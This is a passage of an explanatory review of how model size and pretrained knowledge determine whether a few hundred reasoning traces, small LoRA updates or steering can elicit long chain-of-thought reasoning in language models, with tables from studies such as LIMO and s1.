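# Base-model scale and knowledge thresholds for cheap reasoning elicitation

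## What is cheap reasoning elicitation, and what would a threshold for it be?

Cheap reasoning elicitation means getting a language model to reason at length, and so solve harder problems, with little or no further training. Methods include training on a few hundred worked solutions, changing a tiny share of the model's weights, prompting, and slightly altering its internal activations. About a thousand training examples is a fair upper limit for "cheap".

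Yang (2026), in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, describes a typical case that began with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Training it on 1,000 questions with written-out reasoning took 26 minutes on 16 high-end graphics processors. Its score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. Similar training does little for many other models and harms some. A threshold is, loosely, the point at which such training starts to work.

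### How language models come to reason at length

Language models process text in short pieces called tokens. In pretraining, a model processes often trillions of tokens, and training adjusts its parameters (also called weights) so that it predicts each next token better. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. Many developers end pretraining with mid-training, a stage that uses a smaller, selected mixture rich in mathematics, code or reasoning text. Any training after that is called post-training.

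In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to predict the tokens of example answers. SFT on a broad collection of requests and good replies is the usual first step towards an instruction-tuned model, which answers when asked. Distillation is SFT on text from another model, called the teacher, which is usually stronger. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RL) uses the model's own attempts at a problem instead of example answers. A program checks each final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

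A long chain of thought is step-by-step reasoning, often thousands of tokens long, in which a model checks its work and backtracks when it notices mistakes. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 learned to reason well through large-scale RL. In cheap elicitation, researchers usually collect written solutions, called reasoning traces, from models like these and fine-tune another model on a small number of them.

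Steering changes a model's output without changing its weights. As the model generates text, each layer passes on a long list of numbers, called activations. A researcher adds to these a fixed vector chosen to push the output in a particular direction, such as towards rechecking a result.

Many studies of cheap elicitation, including Yang's, start from an instruction-tuned model, which some of them call the "base model". Such a model has already had some post-training, so its response to elicitation is weaker evidence about what pretraining alone provides.

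### Eliciting and teaching

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes eliciting an ability from teaching it. Fine-tuning elicits an ability when it surfaces structure already in the weights, and teaches one when it adds structure the weights lacked. Test scores cannot separate the two, because a model with a hidden ability and a model without it can both score zero before training and improve with it.

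Teaching a model new material can take far more data than eliciting an ability it already has, and Yang's dissertation has examples of both. In the teaching example, Yang tried to teach Llama 3 8B, a base model from Meta, the contents of 265 articles and stories that it had little knowledge of, 1.3 million tokens in total. Further training on the texts themselves slightly lowered the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about them. Yang then used GPT-4 to turn the texts into 455 million tokens of commentary on the people and things in them, and training on that raised accuracy from 39.5% to 56.2%. This moderate gain took hundreds of millions of tokens, whereas 1,000 traces had nearly doubled a competition score.

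Cheap elicitation can also mean a small change to the weights. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports experiments that trained only a small number of randomly chosen parameters and froze the rest. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95% of it. The share of the gap recovered followed a smooth S-shaped curve as the number of trained parameters increased.

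Donoway and colleagues measure cost as information. Suppose a model trains on n examples in turn. Before each update, record how badly it predicts the answer it is about to see, in bits. Excess description length (EDL) is the sum of those losses minus what n fresh examples would cost the finished model:

EDL = (loss on example 1 + … + loss on example n) − n × (final test loss)

If the answers in the training set are random, nothing carries over to new examples and EDL is about zero, however long the training runs. If the model already holds several candidate rules, one example may be enough to pick the right one. Asked "What is 2 + 2?", a model might reasonably reply "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem", and a single demonstration shows which kind of reply is expected. Part of any early gain comes from learning this, since models pick up the expected answer format quickly. Donoway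 and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the answer tokens, to avoid counting format learning as ability. In *Bits That Count*, which applies the measure to several model families and kinds of task, elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, sometimes no more than one example supplies.

Nobody has found a clean line between eliciting reasoning and teaching it. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) put data, weight changes and prompts on one scale by asking how long a computer program must be, in bits, to reach a given score when it can use the model's weights. The program may contain compressed training examples, a compressed prompt or a weight update, all of which count toward its length. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the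 three pretrained models they tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% unaided. A program of 4,358 bits, roughly half a kilobyte, raised the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. The smallest, SmolLM3 3B, kept improving until the program reached about 6 gigabytes. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled cutoff in that range between "elicited" and "taught", and they decline to pick one. Their tasks need only short answers, so the numbers may not carry over to long reasoning, though the absence of a natural break probably does.

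### From LIMA to LIMO

The idea that a little post-training can have a large effect is older than reasoning models. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompt-reply pairs, about 750,000 tokens. Human judges rated the fine-tuned model's answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases. Zhou and colleagues proposed the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which is that a model acquires almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment teaches it which style and format to use with people.

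Preference ratings, however, are weak evidence of ability. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compares a model trained on the LIMA examples with one trained on 1,000 examples from GSM8K. The LIMA model got many of the mathematics problems wrong and was far less accurate than the GSM8K model. GPT-4o, acting as judge, still preferred the LIMA model's responses more often because of their style.

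In February 2025, *LIMO* (Ye and colleagues) applied the idea to reasoning, which is judged by correctness. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 817 worked solutions and reported higher mathematics scores than the same model reached with 100,000 or more examples. From this they proposed the Less-Is-More Reasoning Hypothesis, which holds that a small number of well-designed demonstrations can bring out sophisticated reasoning where pretraining has comprehensively encoded the knowledge of a domain. According to the paper, the threshold for eliciting such reasoning depends on how complete the model's pretrained knowledge is and how well the examples serve as "cognitive templates", and it is "not dictated by task complexity". These templates show the model how to use its knowledge by splitting a problem into steps, spending more words on the hard ones, and checking results along the way.

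Taken literally, this strong hypothesis implies that reasoning about olympiad problems should be no harder to elicit than reasoning about textbook exercises, provided that the model knows the mathematics behind both. One can test it by giving the same examples to models with different pretraining, or different examples to the same model. But the hypothesis gives no way to measure whether a model's knowledge is "complete", so one can attribute any failure to missing knowledge. It makes firm predictions only if someone measures that knowledge first.

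Yang goes further and claims that pretraining sets the ceiling for all post-training, including RL. The 1,000-trace experiment favours the milder reading that fine-tuning teaches a way of working, because the training worked even though around half of the answers in the traces were wrong. But it doesn't establish a general ceiling. It shows that the ability was easy to elicit in one strong model, where 1,000 examples were enough, and leaves open how much far more training could add to a model that lacks the ability.

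### What "threshold" can mean

"Threshold" most often refers to parameter count, meaning the size of the smallest model in a family that a given intervention helps. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, for instance, 29 traces were enough to help a 32-billion-parameter model but gave small or negative gains at 1.5 and 7 billion. The Less-Is-More hypothesis instead concerns knowledge of the domain, so the same model could be above the threshold in algebra and below it in some area of chemistry. The word can also refer to the amount of pretraining, meaning how many tokens a model of fixed size must have trained on before the intervention starts to help.

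Scale and knowledge are hard to separate in practice. Larger models in a family usually know more, so a result stated in terms of parameter count may actually reflect knowledge. A newer model of the same size may differ from its predecessor in both the amount and the content of its training text.

Whichever meaning is used, a threshold depends on the intervention, budget and benchmark. Vergara-Browne and colleagues formalize this by calling a model (b, δ)-adaptable to a task if some program of at most b bits brings it to a score of δ. The same model can meet the threshold for some values of b and δ and miss it for others. Pretrained Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score and scored far lower with 100,000 bits. Going beyond 10,000 bits barely changed the post-trained version's score, though its post-training had included GSM8K's training problems, which may partly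 explain this.

Failures are also weaker evidence than successes. If 500 traces make a model reason well, that model is above the threshold for 500 traces. If they don't, the model may still be above it, because a better set of 500 might have worked. No procedure can find the shortest program in general, so every measurement is an upper bound on what elicitation requires, and a reported threshold may come down when somebody finds a better method.

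### Pass@k and the usual benchmarks

Thresholds depend on how one keeps score, and a single attempt per problem is a crude way to do it. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries looks the same as a model that never does. The standard remedy is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

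pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.001 and k = 64, this gives 1 − 0.999^64, or about 6%. At k = 1,024 it is about 64%.

In practice p is unknown. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced the measure in this form, shows that putting the observed success rate into the formula gives values that are too low on average. The better method is to draw n samples, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that k of the n, picked without replacement, include at least one correct sample. If one of 64 samples is correct and k is 32, this method gives 50%, because half of the samples are picked, while putting the observed rate into the formula gives about 40%. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out that the method assumes the samples are independent draws from the model.

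Averages over a benchmark can hide a good deal. Suppose two models both score 10% with one attempt per problem. The first solves every problem one time in ten, and its pass@64 is above 99%. The second always solves a tenth of the problems and never solves the rest, so its pass@64 is still 10%. The first has far more for a cheap intervention to work with. (Coverage, the probability that a model already gives to good complete answers, is a fuller version of the same idea.)

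Three benchmarks come up again and again in this literature:

- AIME 2024 consists of the two 15-problem papers of that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.
- MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition-style problems from MATH, an older and larger benchmark.
- GPQA is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Most studies use its hardest 198, called GPQA Diamond. According to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, experts with doctorates get 65% of these right, and skilled non-experts 34%, even with access to the web.

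The AIME format limits what pass@k can show. A blind guess among the 1,000 possible answers is right with p = 0.001, the case worked above, so guessing alone gives a pass@64 of about 6%.

Frontier models have largely saturated these tests. Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026) page lists a top score of 96.4%, and the company no longer runs the test on new models. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA "clearly saturated". *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) explains that MathArena, a platform that tests models on mathematics, has retired its competition benchmarks in favour of research problems. Small open models still have room to improve on the old tests, which are now useful mainly for measuring those models. For example, *SOD* (2026), a study of distillation into small models, uses both AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond.

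AIME 2024 is a rough measure. It has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and at a score of 50% the standard error can be as large as 9 points. Sampling each problem many times does not fix this, because repeated attempts do not add new problems, as *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes. Scores also depend on test conditions. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, before any further training, scores 26.7% in Yang's table and 16.5% in *LIMO*'s. Another problem is contamination, the presence of test problems in the pretraining data. MathArena found strong signs of it in AIME 2024, although *SOD* treats the test as fairly safe for models whose training data end earlier. Contamination is worse than ordinary noise for work on thresholds, because a model that has memorised a problem can look like one that needed only a little elicitation to solve it.

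## What do a few hundred reasoning traces change in a model?

Researchers have tested whether a small set of traces elicits reasoning or teaches it by varying the number and length of the traces, the problems they cover and the mistakes they contain. The results suggest that small trace sets mostly give a model a way of working through problems, and that the mathematical knowledge must already be in the model.

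### Few examples, heavily selected

The Less-Is-More hypothesis rests on an experiment in *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025). In the paper's first version, training on 817 traces raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's scores from 16.5% to 57.1% on AIME 2024 and from 79.4% to 94.8% on MATH-500. In a revised version, a model newly trained on a new set of 800 traces scored 63.3% and 95.6%. The research group's project page, GAIR-NLP's *LIMO* (2025), dates the new dataset and model to 30 July 2025. The six-point difference on AIME 2024 amounts to about two problems, so the versions broadly agree.

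For the revised dataset, Ye and colleagues started with tens of millions of mathematics problems and discarded every one that a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model solved within four attempts. A stronger reasoning model then tried each remaining problem 32 times, and they kept the 2,125 problems it solved one to three times. Three reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1, wrote solutions. A formula scored these on length (30% of the score) and on how often they used words that signal checking ("verify"), tentativeness ("perhaps") or logical connection ("therefore"). The 800 problems with the highest-scoring solutions became the training set. Although the final training run was small, the filtering took far more computation and relied on a model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples.

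Trained on only the top 400 traces, the model reached 57.5% on AIME 2024 and 94.8% on MATH-500. With 2,000 traces, it reached 69.6% and 95.8%. The additional traces helped much more on AIME 2024, the harder benchmark, than on MATH-500, where the model had little room left to improve.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) first published the 1,000-trace experiment that Yang's dissertation recounts. They gathered 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model write a trace for each. They then dropped the questions that either of two Qwen models could already answer and drew most of the 1,000 from the rest, covering many subject areas and favouring long traces. Training on all 59,000 traces took 394 GPU-hours, compared with 7 for the 1,000, and gave similar scores: 53.3% against 50.0% on AIME 2024, 92.8% against 93.0% on MATH-500, and 58.1% against 57.6% on GPQA Diamond.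 The AIME comparison is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 points worse to 20 points better for the full pool, so the extra traces could still help a lot on hard problems.

The choice of 1,000 traces mattered more. Training on a random 1,000 gave 36.7% on AIME 2024, and training on 1,000 chosen only for variety gave 26.7%, the same as the model's score before training. The teacher mattered too. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained on DeepSeek R1's traces for the same 1,000 questions instead, the score on AIME 2025 rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. Since the questions were identical, the improvement must have come from how R1 worked through them.

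### Long traces and short solutions

Training on more examples can make a model worse. Ye and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 100,000 problems from NuminaMath, a public collection with step-by-step solutions, and the model's average score over ten benchmarks fell from 49.9% to 32.3%. They attribute the drop to uncurated reasoning, but the solutions are also short. A NuminaMath sample used in a later study averaged 426 tokens per solution, while the 1,000 traces of Muennighoff and colleagues averaged about 4,700 tokens each.

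Length also varied with quality in LIMO's comparison of reasoning traces. Ye and colleagues took 500 problems with several correct solutions each, sorted the solutions into five quality levels, and trained a separate model on each level. Scores fell with each drop in level. In the first version of the paper, models trained on the two lowest levels averaged 230 and 445 tokens per answer, while models trained on the upper three averaged 4,700 to 5,300. Much of the difference attributed to quality may therefore be a difference in length, which the revised version includes in its scoring formula.

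In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) damaged reasoning traces in controlled ways and showed that length alone is not enough. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 traces with correct answers, then repeated the training with altered copies and, in a separate run, with the same number of traces that ended in wrong answers. They averaged the scores over four mathematics benchmarks.

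| Training data | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None (model before training) | 56.7 |
| Intact traces | 66.3 |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| Sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All reasoning steps deleted, written-up solution kept | 49.5 |
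| Inserted steps, at the highest setting | 44.5 |

The model tolerated many false statements in its training traces, but it gained nothing when the steps no longer followed from one another. Training on clean write-ups without the exploration that led to them was worse than no training, which fits the NuminaMath result. After training on traces with two thirds of the steps deleted, the model used reasoning words 45 times as often as before and wrote nine times as much, but scored only 53.5%. A model can evidently learn the style of long reasoning without the benefit. The words counted in LIMO's formula are therefore unlikely to help by themselves, and more probably mark passages where real checking takes place.

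Structure and content are not fully separate, though. When every digit in the traces was random, the model trained on them became almost useless, even though the traces kept all their steps.

A model also learns from the traces when to stop. When Muennighoff and colleagues cut training examples off at 4,096 tokens, 74% of them lost their endings. The resulting model used three times as many tokens on AIME 2024 as the properly trained model and scored 30.0% instead of 50.0%. Adding "Wait" whenever the properly trained model was about to finish made it continue, which raised its score to 56.7% before the benefit levelled off. Taking the most common of up to 64 answers from the original model did not match the trained model's score, so fine-tuning did more than replace repeated sampling.

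### Traces with wrong answers

Training on intact traces raised scores by 9.6 points in Li and colleagues' experiments. Using traces with wrong answers removed a third of that gain, which they describe as a loss of only 3.2 points. The loss may be partly chance, since their scores are noisy. Removing 20% of the sentences with reasoning words gave a lower average than removing 50%.

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, ran a larger test on four models, three of them base models. They had Qwen3-4B, a small post-trained model, attempt 3,000 competition-style problems 16 times each, which produced 22,222 traces with correct answers and 25,778 with wrong ones. They then trained each model on one set or the other. Averaged over models and two training methods, training on the wrong-answer traces gave 97.7% of the accuracy and 94.7% of the improvement that training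 on the correct ones gave. The second figure is more informative because the first includes what the models could already do before training.

The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks for the standard training method.

| Model | Before training (%) | Correct traces (%) | Wrong-answer traces (%) | pass@16 before (%) | pass@16 after correct traces (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9 | 26.5 | 25.9 | 50.5 | 57.5 |
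| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1 | 42.8 | 43.2 | 62.8 | 69.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1 | 39.2 | 38.0 | 56.3 | 68.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5 | 29.2 | 26.7 | 49.3 | 60.7 |

Results for individual models varied around these averages. With wrong answers, Qwen3-4B-Base did slightly better, while Llama, the only instruction-tuned model of the four, kept just 79% of its gain.

The pass@16 results are perhaps the paper's best evidence that the models already had much of the ability. Before any training, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 62.8% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts, though a single attempt succeeded only 19.1% of the time. Training more than doubled the single-attempt score and added 7 points to pass@16, so it mostly made the model more reliable at problems it could already solve.

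A wrong solution may help because it can still show a sound method. Yu and colleagues give the example of the product 8/4 × 12/8 × 16/12 × … × 2008/2004, where each numerator cancels the next denominator, leaving 2008/4 = 502. In the faulty trace, the teacher uses the same cancellation but starts counting one place late and gets 503/2. The models did not seem to memorise such slips. After training only on wrong answers, Qwen3-4B-Base got 34.6% of those same training problems right, up from about 13%.

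A wrong final answer doesn't reliably indicate that a trace is uninformative, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that many of their wrong-answer traces were nearly correct. Their result therefore applies to local errors made by a competent teacher, and they did not test traces whose whole approach was mistaken.

### Few problems, and easy ones

In a second experiment, Yu and colleagues trained models on the correct solutions from roughly 64,000 attempts, and varied the number of problems from 500 with 128 attempts each to 16,000 with four each. The number of problems made almost no difference. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 43.8% with both 500 and 16,000 problems, and no model's score differed by more than 1.2 points between the two. Five hundred problems cannot cover much of competition mathematics, so the models can hardly have improved by learning many new solutions.

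The third experiment is the most direct attempt to remove new knowledge from the training data. Yu and colleagues had each of two base models try every problem in a pool eight times, and kept only the problems that model solved at least seven times. This left 444 for Qwen3-8B-Base and 643 for Qwen3-14B-Base. They then sampled enough traces to match the size of their earlier training sets, about 50 per problem for the 8B model and 35 for the 14B model. Both models improved on all the mathematics benchmarks tested, and came close to the same models trained on 3,000 random problems, which had taken the 14B model to an average of 47.5%. Since the models could already solve the training problems, learning new answers cannot explain the gain.

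Ye and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, that hard problems work better. They compared three sets of 500 problems, and R1 wrote all the solutions. The model trained on past AIME problems did best, scoring 51.5% on AIME 2024, and the choice of problems alone accounted for 16 points. But harder problems also draw longer solutions, so the effect of difficulty is hard to separate from the effect of length. Yu and colleagues also compared easy problems with random ones, not with very hard ones as Ye and colleagues did.

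The subject of the traces may not matter much either. When Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on science traces, its average mathematics score rose from 19.1% to 44.6%, slightly higher than with mathematics traces. With science traces that reached wrong answers, the score was 43.7%.

### How much of the gain is long reasoning?

Most of these experiments use fairly short solutions. In the main experiments, Yu and colleagues switched off Qwen3-4B's optional extended thinking phase, and the traces averaged 1,337 tokens. After training on them, Qwen3-4B-Base wrote about 1,500 tokens per answer, up from 1,400, so its 24-point gain cannot come from thinking longer. Some of the gain may come from learning the format.

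Traces with the thinking phase on averaged 9,062 tokens. They raised the same model's average by only 3 points more, to 45.6%, but nearly doubled its AIME 2024 score, from 12.3% to 24.4%. Long reasoning seems to matter mainly on the hardest problems. The correctness result also holds for these longer traces, with a slightly larger gap. In a separate comparison, correct traces gave an average of 46.5% and wrong-answer traces gave 44.4%.

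A comparison of two loss functions gives a clue to what the long traces add. For each token in an example, let p be the probability that the model gives it. Standard SFT minimises −log p, and an alternative minimises −p. Their gradients, the directions and sizes of the updates to the weights, are related by

∇(−log p) = (1/p) × ∇(−p)

A token the model gives a 1% probability counts 100 times as much under the standard loss as under the alternative loss. The alternative mostly strengthens tokens that were already likely. On short NuminaMath solutions, this was enough to raise Qwen2.5-7B from 20.1% to 33.9%, while the standard loss left it at 19.9%. On long traces, the standard loss did better, reaching 46.4% compared with 17.0% for the alternative.

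Yu and colleagues attribute the reversal to the many unlikely tokens in long traces, which occur where a solver backtracks or tries another hypothesis. On their account, a base model improves a good deal when training only sharpens its existing tendencies, but long reasoning also requires steps it rarely takes unprompted. These steps are general and recur in almost every trace, which may be why a few hundred examples can be enough to teach them.

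### The inference to pretrained knowledge

Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that pretraining had already exposed their model to a lot of reasoning, so fine-tuning "just activates" the ability. Yu and colleagues' version, the Behavioral Hypothesis, holds that distilling long reasoning mainly teaches a model structured problem-solving habits, which it applies to its existing knowledge.

The size of the datasets supports this. The 1,000 traces contain 4.7 million tokens, about 1% of what Yang's teaching experiment used, and nearly half of them end in wrong answers, so they seem unlikely to contain the mathematics needed for AIME. There is also evidence from LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Earlier studies had found LoRA clearly worse than full fine-tuning on tasks that depend on new knowledge, but Li and colleagues found that it did about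 as well for long reasoning, which suggests that little new knowledge was involved.

Pang, Cao and Luo (2025), in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, studied tasks that follow one fixed procedure, such as deciding whether two numbers in company reports refer to the same fact. Before a round of RL, they fine-tuned a model on explanations written by people. Using a tenth as many explanations, or corrupting a quarter of them, lowered performance only slightly. They distinguish such tasks from open-ended mathematics, where each problem may need a different strategy. A few hundred traces can show one procedure in full, but only a sample of the strategies that competition problems require. The model must already have the other strategies, the relevant facts, and the ability to carry out single steps correctly. It must also be able to recognise errors to gain much from checking its work.

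The most obvious gap in this argument is that Yu and colleagues used tens of thousands of traces, even when these covered only 500 problems. One of their side experiments used far fewer. With 512 correct traces and more passes over the data, Qwen3-1.7B-Base averaged 20.4%, about two thirds of the gain it made with 22,222 traces. Adding 2,560 traces with wrong answers raised the average to 26.4%, level with the full set. But even with the full set, the model scored only 4.4% on AIME 2024, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether a few hundred examples can elicit competition-level reasoning.

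Using problems the students could already solve doesn't rule out knowledge transfer either, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. A model that reliably solves a problem has one way to solve it, and may learn several others from 50 traces that are useful on other problems. The teacher in that experiment was smaller than both students, so they probably learned few facts from it, but its post-training may have given it methods they lacked.

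These experiments vary the traces far more than they vary the student model's knowledge, so they make it plausible that knowledge is a precondition but cannot confirm it. However, Ye and colleagues once gave the same traces to an older Qwen model of the same size, and it gained far less.

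## How large must a model be before a few traces help?

Size is the easiest property of a student model to vary, because developers often train the same kind of model at several sizes. In most experiments that compare these sizes, the largest models gain the most from a given set of traces, while the smallest gain little or get worse. The size at which traces begin to help is much less consistent across experiments.

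### Twenty-nine traces

In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, 29 traces from DeepSeek R1 clearly helped only the largest of three instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models (1.5B, 7B and 32B parameters).

Training on the traces lowered the smaller models' validation loss, which measures how badly a model predicts examples kept out of training. The models got better at predicting reasoning text, but their reasoning did not improve much.

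One likely explanation is that the loss averages over every token in a trace, and many of those tokens are matters of phrasing. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) compared a 3B model before and after training on long traces. The tokens whose ranking among possible next tokens shifted furthest were mostly stylistic, such as "wait", "But" and "Let". A model can lower its loss by learning when to write such words, without getting better at the reasoning steps between them.

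### A very small update to a large model

The 32B model has more than twenty times as many weights as the 1.5B model, so perhaps fine-tuning can store more new material in it. The 29-trace study addressed this possibility by also training 32B models with a rank-1 LoRA, the most restricted form of the method.

Each layer of a language model multiplies its input by several large grids of weights, called matrices. A rank-1 LoRA leaves each matrix W as it is and trains only two lists of numbers, a and b, to go with it. For an input x, the output becomes

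output = xW + (x · a) b

The number x · a measures how strongly the input x points in the direction a. The layer multiplies b by this number and adds the result to its output. For a matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, full fine-tuning trains 25 million weights, while a rank-1 LoRA trains 10,000.

Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, give detailed scores for an update of this kind. They adapted all seven matrices in every layer of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (448 in total) and trained on R1's traces for the 1,000 questions Muennighoff and colleagues selected.

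| Benchmark | Before training (%) | Rank-1 LoRA (%) | Full fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (without figures) | 23.3 | 50.0 | 60.0 |
| MATH-500 | 83.4 | 91.0 | 92.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.0 | 58.1 | 59.1 |

The rank-1 update achieved 73% of the full gain on AIME 2024, 86% on MATH-500 and 90% on GPQA Diamond. It trains just under ten million parameters, less than 0.03% of the number in the model. Full fine-tuning of a 1.5B model trains about 150 times as many, so the number of trainable parameters cannot explain why the larger model gains more.

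However, ten million numbers can easily hold the contents of 29 traces, so the size of the update does not by itself show that the model learned nothing new. The small number of traces is better evidence of that. The experiment also rules out only one advantage of size. A larger model usually knows more and probably makes fewer mistakes in each step, and a tiny update can draw on both of these strengths.

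Small models may need larger updates as well as more examples. In *Plasticity vs. Rigidity*, Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti (2026) trained models of about 1.5 billion parameters or fewer with RL for under 24 hours on a single GPU. Rank-8 LoRAs consistently failed, while rank-256 LoRAs improved standard instruction-tuned models. Because this study used RL rather than SFT on traces, the contrast with rank 1 at 32B is only suggestive.

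### Long traces compared with short solutions

The 29-trace experiment covers three model sizes. Li, Yue and colleagues gave the same problems to ten instruction-tuned student models, six from the Qwen2.5 family and four from Meta's Llama family.

They began with the 7,500 training problems of MATH. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, wrote long traces for these problems, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote short step-by-step solutions. Li, Yue and colleagues kept the problems that both teachers had solved, and trained one copy of each student on the long traces and another on the short solutions. They then averaged each copy's scores over five mathematics benchmarks: GSM8K, MATH, AIME 2024, OlympiadBench (a set of olympiad-level problems) and AMC 2023, a contest easier than AIME. The long-chain gap is the difference between the two averages:

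long-chain gap = score after long traces − score after short solutions

| Student | After long traces (%) | After short solutions (%) | Long-chain gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | −4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | −7.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | +1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | +4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | +13.7 |
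| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | −3.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | −0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | +3.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.2 | 54.3 | +3.8 |

In both families the gap changes sign somewhere between 3 billion and 7 or 8 billion parameters. This doesn't show how large a model must be before long traces help, because the gap compares training on long traces with training on short solutions, not with no training. Where the gap is negative, short solutions worked better, but long traces may still have helped the student. The training sets were also probably several times larger than the thousand or so examples that count as few here.

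The choice of teacher also affects the comparison. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was both the author of the short solutions and the largest Qwen student, so it trained on its own answers and probably learned little from them. Its 13.7-point gap is therefore close to what a comparison with the untrained model would show. The smaller Qwen students trained on short solutions from a much stronger model, which raised the baseline for the long traces. This difference may explain part of the upward trend in the table.

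The 1.5B Qwen student scored 10.7 points lower on MATH and 7.9 lower on GSM8K when trained on long traces instead of short solutions. Both benchmarks have far more problems than AIME, so the disadvantage at that size is unlikely to be chance. At 7B, the evidence that long traces help is weak. The student trained on them solved four AIME problems and the one trained on short solutions solved two, and the two extra problems account for 1.3 points of its 1.7-point lead. At 32B, long traces made almost no difference on GSM8K, where both students scored above 94%, but they raised the AIME score from 10% to 40% and the AMC score from 62.5% to 85%.

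Some small students seem to fail because they do not stop generating. Li, Yue and colleagues describe a 3B student that, after training on long traces, repeated its thoughts and never finished. Its answers averaged 3,385 tokens, compared with 576 after training on short solutions. *Ministral 3* (2026), a report on a family of models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, describes the same problem in a pretrained 3B model. Ordinary SFT on a mixture that included long reasoning traces left it "brittle" and repetitive, and some of its outputs never ended.

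Even within this study, size does not fully explain the long-chain gap. The gap was wider in small base models than in small instruction-tuned ones, and narrower in a 1.5B model specialised in mathematics. Li, Yue and colleagues suspect that small student models lack domain knowledge.

They ran a similar comparison of teachers, training one copy of each student on solutions from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and another on solutions from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. With the stronger teacher, the Qwen students scored 3.5 points lower at 0.5B, 0.8 lower at 1.5B and almost the same at 3B. The larger Qwen students scored higher with it, by 6.6 points at 7B, 3.0 at 14B and 6.5 at 32B. Among the Llama students, only the 1B model did worse with the stronger teacher.

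The sign therefore changes at a smaller size than it does for long traces, and the exact point depends on the teachers compared. With a pair of Llama teachers, for example, the 1.5B Qwen student did 1.1 points better with the stronger teacher, while the 3B student did 0.3 points worse. Differences this small are weak evidence about any particular size.

### The LIMO and s1 traces on smaller models

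Tests of the LIMO and s1 training sets on smaller models address the original question more directly, because they use about a thousand traces and report scores before training. *Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tests both sets on Phi-4-Mini, Microsoft's 3.8B model. *LIMR* (Li, Zou and Liu, 2025) tests both on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics. The table adds the 32B results of Ye and colleagues and of Ward and colleagues for comparison. The last row uses R1's traces for the s1 questions.

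| Model | Traces | AIME 2024 before (%) | AIME 2024 after (%) | MATH-500 before (%) | MATH-500 after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Mini (3.8B) | LIMO | 10.0 | 6.7 | 71.8 | 57.8 |
| Phi-4-Mini (3.8B) | s1 | 10.0 | 3.0 | 71.8 | 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LIMO | 16.7 | 15.8 | 52.4 | 65.0 |
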